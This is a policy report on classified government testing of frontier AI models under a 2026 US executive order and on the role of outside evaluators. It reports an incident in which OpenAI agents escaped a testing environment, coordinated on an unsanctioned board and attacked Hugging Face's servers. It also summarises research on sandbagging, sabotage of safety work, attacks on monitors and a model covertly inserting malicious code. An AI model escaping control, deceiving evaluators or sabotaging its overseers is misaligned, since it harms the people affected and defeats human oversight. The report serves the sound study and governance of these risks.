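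The rules for the 30-day review could affect evaluators more directly. During that period, companies would have to limit their employees' access to the model, hold it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. If Anthropic's own risk assessors lost access for a month, the METR team inside the company would presumably lose it too, perhaps when its findings could most affect the release. Protect Democracy's lawyers describe the government's access during the review as exclusive. The order does not use that word, and it leaves open whether a company could let METR or Apollo test the model at the same time.

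The identities of the trusted partners are also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the partners might include foreign governments.

### The NSA's part

The NSA wants more than the order requires. In an August talk, Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said the NSA was in discussions with leading developers and wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies or confirm that any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*).

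On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. According to the article, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime, but did not name the models or the sources for this claim, or explain what "rejected" means in a programme that companies may decline to join. If the claim is accurate, the government has been making release decisions that outsiders cannot examine, which is a much bigger change than a classified benchmark.

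VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

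A public report could have helped attackers, which was a good reason to keep the details secret. But outsiders did not even know there was a danger to evaluate until months later, when the companies and the government chose to tell them.

The intelligence agencies' role may grow. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* on a new "super intelligence" task force meant to reconcile factions in the Cabinet. VandeHei reports that Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it.

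### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan group that works to prevent authoritarian government in the United States, has tried to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

On 7 August 2026, the group sent matching requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, records identifying the companies involved, and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under another part of the order.

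Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes how the agencies responded when the group wanted the request expedited. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to resend the request by other means. The bureau and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite it.

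Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It asked for a preliminary injunction that would make them finish searching by 15 September and either produce the records or justify withholding them by the end of the month. It argued that developers release frontier models every few weeks or months, so an ordinary lawsuit would end long after the records had stopped being useful. It said it was seeking only the rules around the classified benchmark and thresholds, and that it understood those rules to be unclassified. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's public explanation of the case, added that experts outside the executive branch had no oversight of the programme.

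The two sides reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on the 15th, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- documents given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

The government replied on 30 October and withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The details below come from Bot Mutiny, a small news site, whose article *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the withheld records.

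| Withheld record | Length | Date | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model before release | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

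Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice and internal deliberations. The index contains no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

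The use of exemption 1 for the framework is the most surprising part of the reply. The exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, but in August the White House had described the framework as unclassified. The White House had also reviewed the framework with company staff, who would have needed clearances if it had been classified at the time.

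Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or the August remark may have been careless. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, if a senior official takes part in or directs the work and each document is considered separately. The letter's wording does little to show which explanation is right, because officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the three classification levels.

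No ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early December 2026. If the case continues, the judge can inspect the records privately and decide whether each exemption applies. Courts usually give considerable weight to the government's judgement about harm to national security, so Protect Democracy may do better to point out the contradiction with the August statement than to argue that the framework is harmless. It also seems hard to defend the claim that nothing in seven pages of voluntary rules could safely be released, particularly when Trump published the order behind them.

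Even without the text, the index shows that officials were already identifying the trusted partners to AI labs on 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. The government also justified its secrecy by saying it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. This suggests they are mostly organisations that buy or use AI models, such as companies defending their own networks. An evaluator might be among them, but the government does not appear to have chosen partners for their ability to test models independently.

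### Models on classified networks

The order deals mainly with models that companies are about to release. Three days later, Trump addressed the government's own use of AI in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11). According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The agencies must ensure that any AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within the law. NSPM-11 also directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, work that could include joint testing.

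The agencies that want to use a model are therefore also responsible for checking that it is fit to use, and they can get help from the company that sells it. Neither provision gives outside evaluators a role, although an agency could hire them.

An agency can use a commercial model without having a copy on a classified network. Bennet lists several possibilities, including a service that the company hosts and a model running in an environment the government controls. The difference matters for evaluation because the developer may still be able to monitor how the model behaves on a service it hosts, but would need the government's permission to do so on a classified network.

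OpenAI addressed this problem in the terms it announced for its Pentagon agreement at the end of February 2026. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety systems. It also said cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop".

If OpenAI has carried this out, a few AI safety specialists can lawfully see some of how its models behave in classified work. That would be evidence that the clearance rules do not exclude all such people. But "in the loop" could mean anything from running their own tests on live systems to answering officials' questions. The researchers are also OpenAI employees, and they could not describe a classified failure to their uncleared colleagues, let alone to METR or the public.

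Developers may not have much leverage to insist on such terms. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Allen cites the dispute as an example of the administration retaliating against AI companies that limit how their technology is used. An evaluator that depended on a developer to sponsor its clearance could lose its access in a similar dispute, even if its own relations with the government were good.

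### Outside evaluators and the programme

The order has one provision that could directly help outside evaluators, which provides for sharing the benchmark assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". "Researchers" could include METR, Apollo or a university team. However, the order sets no criteria for what is appropriate and gives nobody a right to see an assessment. At least some of the results are probably classified, so a researcher might also need a clearance. A researcher who received only a score could not check whether the test was sound.

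The Federation of American Scientists has proposed adding independent assessors to the programme, but there is no public sign that the government has done so.

The programme has also reduced what the public learns from the government's less secret testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

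Evaluators have continued to do detailed work on private models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal testing environment and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to investigate. Using about 1,300 transcripts, they reconstructed how roughly 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and how some 700 of them joined the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident and on the same day as OpenAI's report. Protect Democracy cited this work in its complaint and argued that such evaluators could not know whether the government's framework tested for the same kind of failure.

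METR and Redwood needed only OpenAI's consent to read those transcripts. If the agents had run on an NSA network, the agency would have had to sponsor the investigators, clear them and approve what they published. There is no public record of an outside evaluator asking for that kind of access under the 2026 programme, so nobody outside the government knows how officials would respond.

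## Three views on who should test a classified model

People who want powerful AI models checked often disagree about who should do it. Some would leave the job to government officials. Others would give outside experts clearances so they could test models in secret. Many civil-society critics would rather classify as little as possible, so that anyone competent can check the results. Many people combine parts of these positions. Nearly all of the recent argument concerns private models under Executive Order 14409, and it doesn't always apply to government-owned models.

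### Keeping the tests inside government

The Trump administration already takes this approach in its classified testing programme, where the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Some of its supporters want developers to tell the government about more of their systems. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials set up in 2021, wants developers to disclose any system, "no matter the stage of development", that reaches their own state of the art on the classified benchmark.

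Others want a more capable government. Staff at IAPS welcomed the order as a step towards "the institutional infrastructure we need to detect, respond, and recover" from national security crises involving AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, senior fellow Vinh Nguyen wrote that the order provides a framework for reviewing new models, but that defining a covered model will be its hardest provision to carry out. Neither view requires the government to exclude outsiders.

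One argument for excluding outside evaluators is that the tests can contain secrets. To judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know the right answer, which is secret. A good cyber test might include software flaws that the NSA has found and nobody has fixed. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is one of the order's sharper critics but accepts this point, writing in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also helps keep tests out of models' training data, where they can make later scores less meaningful.

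Supporters also worry about theft. Anyone with access to a secret model may make mistakes or become a target for foreign spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for tight security in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay predicting that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that leading AI companies "treat security as an afterthought", and compared leaving superintelligence to a startup with developing atomic bombs "by letting Uber just improvise". He wanted the core researchers to undergo strict vetting and work in a SCIF. But the risk from an evaluator depends a good deal on the kind of access. Someone who can only send prompts to a model on a government computer would find it hard to steal its weights.

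The remaining argument is about legitimacy. The president chooses the NSA director, and Congress can cut the agency's budget or summon the director to testify. METR's staff answer to a board and, less directly, to donors. There is a reasonable case for giving the decision to someone with a public mandate when a test result could delay a valuable product or expose a weakness in the country's defences.

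Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" in a letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They were objecting to companies judging themselves, so their argument supports independent evaluators as much as government ones.

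The argument from legitimacy also depends on elected leaders finding out when the testers get something wrong, but in the most secret programmes only a few members of Congress would know that a model existed. Some critics doubt that the NSA should have the power to assess and label models. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A company can decline to hand over a model for review, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing and labelling it.

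### Clearing outsiders

A government could keep a model secret and still get a second opinion from outside the agency in charge. The most detailed American proposal of this kind comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. An FFRDC is a non-profit body that works for a US agency under a long-term sponsoring agreement. The federation also describes the proposal at length in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which introduces its latest AI policy fellows.

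Liu's main objection to the current programme is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Designating a model unnecessarily wastes the developer's time and the government's effort, while missing one that warrants designation may lead the developer to release it without the safeguards it needs. Liu also thinks companies have less reason to volunteer because they can't examine the benchmarks or find out whether officials apply them consistently across firms.

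The NSA sets the standard with two other departments. But nobody else has to repeat its measurements, so Liu's objection mostly holds.

The proposal names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

According to the Federation of American Scientists, all four have done classified work on cybersecurity and machine learning and already have the staff and secure facilities. As a precedent, Liu cites the Software Engineering Institute's work helping the Defense Department develop its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which turned loose expectations of defence contractors into requirements that auditors could check.

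Much of Liu's case depends on who pays the FFRDCs. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, and their money comes from federal agencies, so an AI company can't reward them for a favourable result or threaten to take its business elsewhere. Liu concludes that they have no stake in whether a model becomes a covered frontier model. That is an advantage over a commercial auditor hired by the developer. But FFRDCs are much less independent of the government than of developers, because the government funds them and would also make the decision they were checking. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center. Liu admits that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on having the NSA check its own work.

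The assessment would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns it to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives the FFRDC access directly.
3. The FFRDC tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs. It might test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, and whether its safeguards hold up against repeated jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions).
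4. The FFRDC sends its sponsor a classified report covering its methods, results and the model's limitations. For each standard, it reports that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA director considers the report and makes the final decision.

Liu borrowed this division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a cloud provider's security and write a report, but agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. An NSA director could likewise overrule an FFRDC, but its report would at least give an inspector general or a cleared member of Congress a record to ask about.

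The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for facilities, hiring and computing power in the first year, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Liu expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, so the continuing cost would be roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The work would take an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress currently lets the Defense Department allocate to its FFRDCs. These figures are rough, and Liu notes that the department would need to make a formal estimate. The department could start with a one-year pilot.

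The obvious alternative is CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that already tests models. Liu doubts it has the money or staff to complete enough evaluations within the order's 30-day limit. Liu also thinks the administration is unlikely to move the work to a public-facing body, because it wants national security agencies to keep control. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* would give the Commerce Department its own FFRDC to work alongside CAISI.

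Liu's other recommendation is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organisations that receive a covered model before the public does. A partner might have to show how early access would help it protect critical infrastructure, prove that it could keep the model secure and agree to log its use. Liu estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million. They would make the selection fairer to small infrastructure companies but wouldn't help evaluators much. METR, for example, would have trouble qualifying because it tests models and does not run or defend power grids, hospitals or banks.

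Using an FFRDC would also be quite different from clearing an evaluator such as METR:

| | FFRDC under Liu's proposal | METR with clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances and secure sites | Already has both | Would need a sponsor, clearances and somewhere to work |
| Main source of money | Federal agencies | Donors |
| What it would test | Abilities in the agencies' classified benchmark | Possibly also deception, sabotage and loss of control |
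| Who would read the findings | Its sponsor and the NSA | Cleared officials, plus the public if the government allowed it |
| Who would decide about the model | The NSA director | Government officials |

An FFRDC could start much sooner and might well make the NSA's decisions more accurate, but it would measure only the cyber abilities that the order covers. If the government cleared METR or Apollo Research, it might learn about problems that nobody had asked an FFRDC to look for. It would also have to let them choose some of their tests, which officials may find harder to accept than a second measurement against the government's own benchmark.

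### Keeping models and findings unclassified

Scientists usually find errors by repeating each other's experiments and arguing about the results. If a government classifies a model and everything its testers learn, only the people it gives access to can do this. The Biometric Update article *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* objects that independent researchers would struggle to tell where the NSA's threshold lies, whether the agency applies it consistently, and whether it reflects any threats beyond the ones intelligence agencies care about most.

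Openness is especially valuable because the testing methods are still immature. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", test results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and benchmarks stop being useful once models reach the top scores. Outsiders can be fairly confident that a car crash test measured the right things, but they have much less reason to trust a secret score for an AI model.

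Hickok makes this argument on democratic grounds. When the US government approves drugs, checks vehicle safety or grants environmental permits, it publishes at least some of its criteria or leaves records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Hickok adds that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their own use. This seems a strong practical point, because an American company selling a model abroad may need a safety assessment its customers can read.

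Protect Democracy has pursued the same cause in court. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the White House science office gave the group 132 pages of records in September, almost entirely blacked out. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, that people disagree about how to handle AI risk but "there's one clearly wrong way: in secrecy". She was concerned about corruption and about mistakes that more openness could prevent.

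Some Republicans also took an interest after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina raised those reports in a June letter (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026).

Hardly any of these critics want the government to publish everything. Michelle De Mooy, a technology policy consultant, makes the most practical case for limited secrecy. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review powerful models before release, and she wants classification to protect "specific technical findings, not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process".

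De Mooy's precedent is export control. For decades, the US government has published the limits that determine which encryption products and computer chips need a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own methods of assessment secret. A company can look up the limits and work out whether its product needs a licence. De Mooy would do something similar for AI, with a public list of the abilities that trigger a review and perhaps a public limit on computing power as a first screen. She warns against relying on computing power alone, because a developer can stay below the limit or make a model more capable after training.

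De Mooy also wants a time limit on each review. Once it expired, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal. The public would get annual figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, as well as prompt notice of any restriction. Outside evaluators would learn a lot about the process from this, though they still couldn't repeat the tests.

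The preference for openness predates today's AI models. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson examined fears that the Soviet Union was gaining from open American science. It concluded that staying ahead in science would protect the country better than keeping research secret. President Ronald Reagan turned much of that thinking into policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Under the directive, the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires control, and otherwise leave the results open unless a statute restricts them. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

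NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development, design and production. A university team with a federal grant to study how models recognise tests would therefore have a strong claim to publish, much stronger than that of a team that found a particular weakness in a secret government model. The directive supports a presumption of openness, but it lets the government classify research and gives nobody a right to see a secret model.

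The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, called secrecy "a form of government regulation" in its unanimous report of March 1997. Most regulations tell people what they must do, so officials have to publish them, but secrecy controls what people may know, and they usually can't find out what has been kept from them. The commissioners expected officials to overuse secrecy as they overuse other kinds of regulation, with fewer people able to object. They also thought the government would protect its important secrets better if it had fewer secrets.

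The commission wanted Congress to write the principles of classification into law and require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the possible harm. Congress never passed such a law, which would have required officials to make that comparison before classifying an AI model's test results. The current executive order doesn't require it when an official first classifies information.

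### What bills in Congress would change

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September, combines government testing with a possible role for cleared outsiders. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and, unlike Trump's order, make participation compulsory. Developers of advanced systems would have to give the department model weights, training data and code on request. They couldn't release a system without complying, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day.

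The department would offer classified testing and, "to the extent feasible", arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments". This is the clearest support in any of these bills for letting outsiders do classified testing. The bill doesn't name the assessors, limit them to FFRDCs or explain how they would get clearances, and "to the extent feasible" would let officials do without them. The tests would cover much more than hacking. The department's plan for Congress would have to discuss self-replication and scheming, which the bill defines as an AI system's attempts to deceive the people who design or operate it. These topics are much closer than hacking to what METR and Apollo study.

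The bill would also require the department to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for government oversight if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The FRONTIER Act would instead create a regulated market for outside evaluation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have to hire one.

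The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. Auditors would also check every year whether large developers had complied with their own safety plans, and the developers would publish redacted reports of the audits. The GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

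OpenAI supports the proposal, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the proposal's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases and asked for further improvements.

The FRONTIER Act would be less useful to anyone trying to test a state-controlled model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a verifier might have no authority to examine how an agency used a model on a classified network. The bill also applies to developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, so a government laboratory that built models only for its own use might not be covered at all. The GAO would check whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but the summary doesn't mention independence from the government.

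A third group of lawmakers, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work, and Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself". The same principle would seem to apply to a government that built or ran its own models, but the sponsors' statements are about companies.

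Two narrower bills would strengthen the government's own testing. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law and create places to test AI with the national laboratories, according to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The TEST AI Act is meant to ensure that the AI systems federal agencies use are trustworthy and secure, according to the Office of Sen. Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025).

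None of these measures is close to becoming law. In September, Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the election recess and that Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Writers on a state-run AI project

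The bills were mostly written on the assumption that companies will keep building frontier models, but a few writers have considered what would happen if a government took over. Aschenbrenner thought this would bring better security and a proper chain of command. He expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with a big defence contractor than to outright nationalisation, with the leading researchers working together at a secure site. He relied on Congress, the courts and the rest of the constitutional system to restrain the people in charge. Outside evaluators play no real part in his plan.

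Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. After considering the effects on the race to build AGI, the security of the technology and the concentration of power, the paper tentatively opposes merging Western efforts into one project, mainly because whoever controlled the only project could gain enormous power. It also questions whether a single project would be more secure, since rivals would have a stronger reason to attack it.

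Their argument implies that a single secret project would be harder for outsiders to test than competing companies. Companies that compete for customers have to let people use their models, and an evaluator can learn something just by being a customer. Developers can also be embarrassed when a competitor gives evaluators more access. A single secret project would face neither pressure, so outsiders would need a legal route to access or a sympathetic official. The problem would be smaller if the project still sold some of its models.

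Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who worked as a national security lawyer in the Biden White House, is more concerned with how a democracy can supervise AI that it has to keep secret. The title of her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) refers to two layers of obscurity: even experts struggle to explain why an AI system behaves as it does, and national security agencies hide their systems from most experts. A member of Congress with full access to an agency's files might still not understand how its AI worked or when it was likely to fail.

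Deeks accepts that ordinary public scrutiny won't reach much of this work and looks for substitutes. These include congressional committees, inspectors general and agency lawyers, as well as technology companies and foreign allies, which can refuse to cooperate if they distrust a system. She also proposes a law for the riskiest uses of AI in national security, modelled on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and inform Congress.

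Having a president sign an approval for a secret model and a committee read it would establish who was responsible for the model. That is valuable, but it wouldn't tell them whether the model was safe. Both would depend on somebody's technical assessment, and if the only one came from the agency that wants to use the model, they would have little to check it against. Cleared evaluators could provide a second assessment, even if they never published their findings.

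### Where the views divide

The three views part ways on five questions of fact:

1. Could government testers find the most important dangers in a model without help from outsiders?
2. Could a government clear outside evaluators quickly enough for their findings to affect decisions about the model?
3. Would evaluators remain independent if the government controlled their clearances, their access and perhaps their funding?
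4. How much could evaluators or officials tell the public without doing serious harm to national security?
5. Could technical methods let outsiders run or verify tests without seeing the secrets in the model or the test?

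## Whether government testers could do without outsiders

Leaving classified models to government testers makes sense only if those testers are skilled enough to find the main dangers and independent enough to report them. Three government bodies can be judged on their public records: CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit; the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons; and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three have mostly tested models built by private companies, so their records are better evidence of skill than of independence.

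### CAISI and its taskforce

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Most of the center's published work still carries the CAISI name.

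According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CDO Magazine reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

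Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do and not just how often they refuse. NIST (2026) noted that the agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

CAISI relies on an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) for specialist knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had grown to more than 10 agencies, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026). Its members advise on evaluations and sometimes take part in them. This is a strength because a government biologist may be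 able to tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, which a machine-learning researcher usually can't.

The public can judge only a small part of this work. CAISI's recent published assessments include those of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, and they found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Outsiders can repeat the tests on open models like these, but not on an unreleased American one. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but officials have reportedly since told CAISI to pause its public reports.

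CAISI has also looked outside government for help. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers, and CAISI signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. It seems to need the help, since Liu doubts that it has enough staff for the 30-day reviews.

### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA's experts already have the secret knowledge needed to test a model for nuclear risks. In April 2024 they began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

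After a year of such tests, Anthropic and the NNSA started building a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The NNSA could not share all its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They worked around this in four steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
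2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, using examples from the NNSA. There were more than 300, FedScoop reported.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones. Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 80. The absence of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly since harmless conversations are far more common in real use.

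Anthropic found some false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

The project is good evidence that government specialists can contribute something outsiders lack. But Anthropic did the machine-learning work, and the published figures measure a filter's performance, not how much Claude could help a weapons designer without the filter.

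### What AISI has done

The UK's AISI is the best example in favour of relying on officials. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had one AI researcher in June 2023. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, including research directors with established reputations, according to UK AISI (2024). Developers let it test models before release and let it turn off filters that ordinary users can't. UK AISI has argued that state evaluators can also draw on national security information that others don't have.

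It still publishes a great deal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists dozens of later findings, many of them on subjects that people associate with METR and Apollo Research:

- In November 2025 it described its alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them unreleased.
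- In December 2025 it compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.
- In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.
- In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally.
- In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, slipped malicious code into other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

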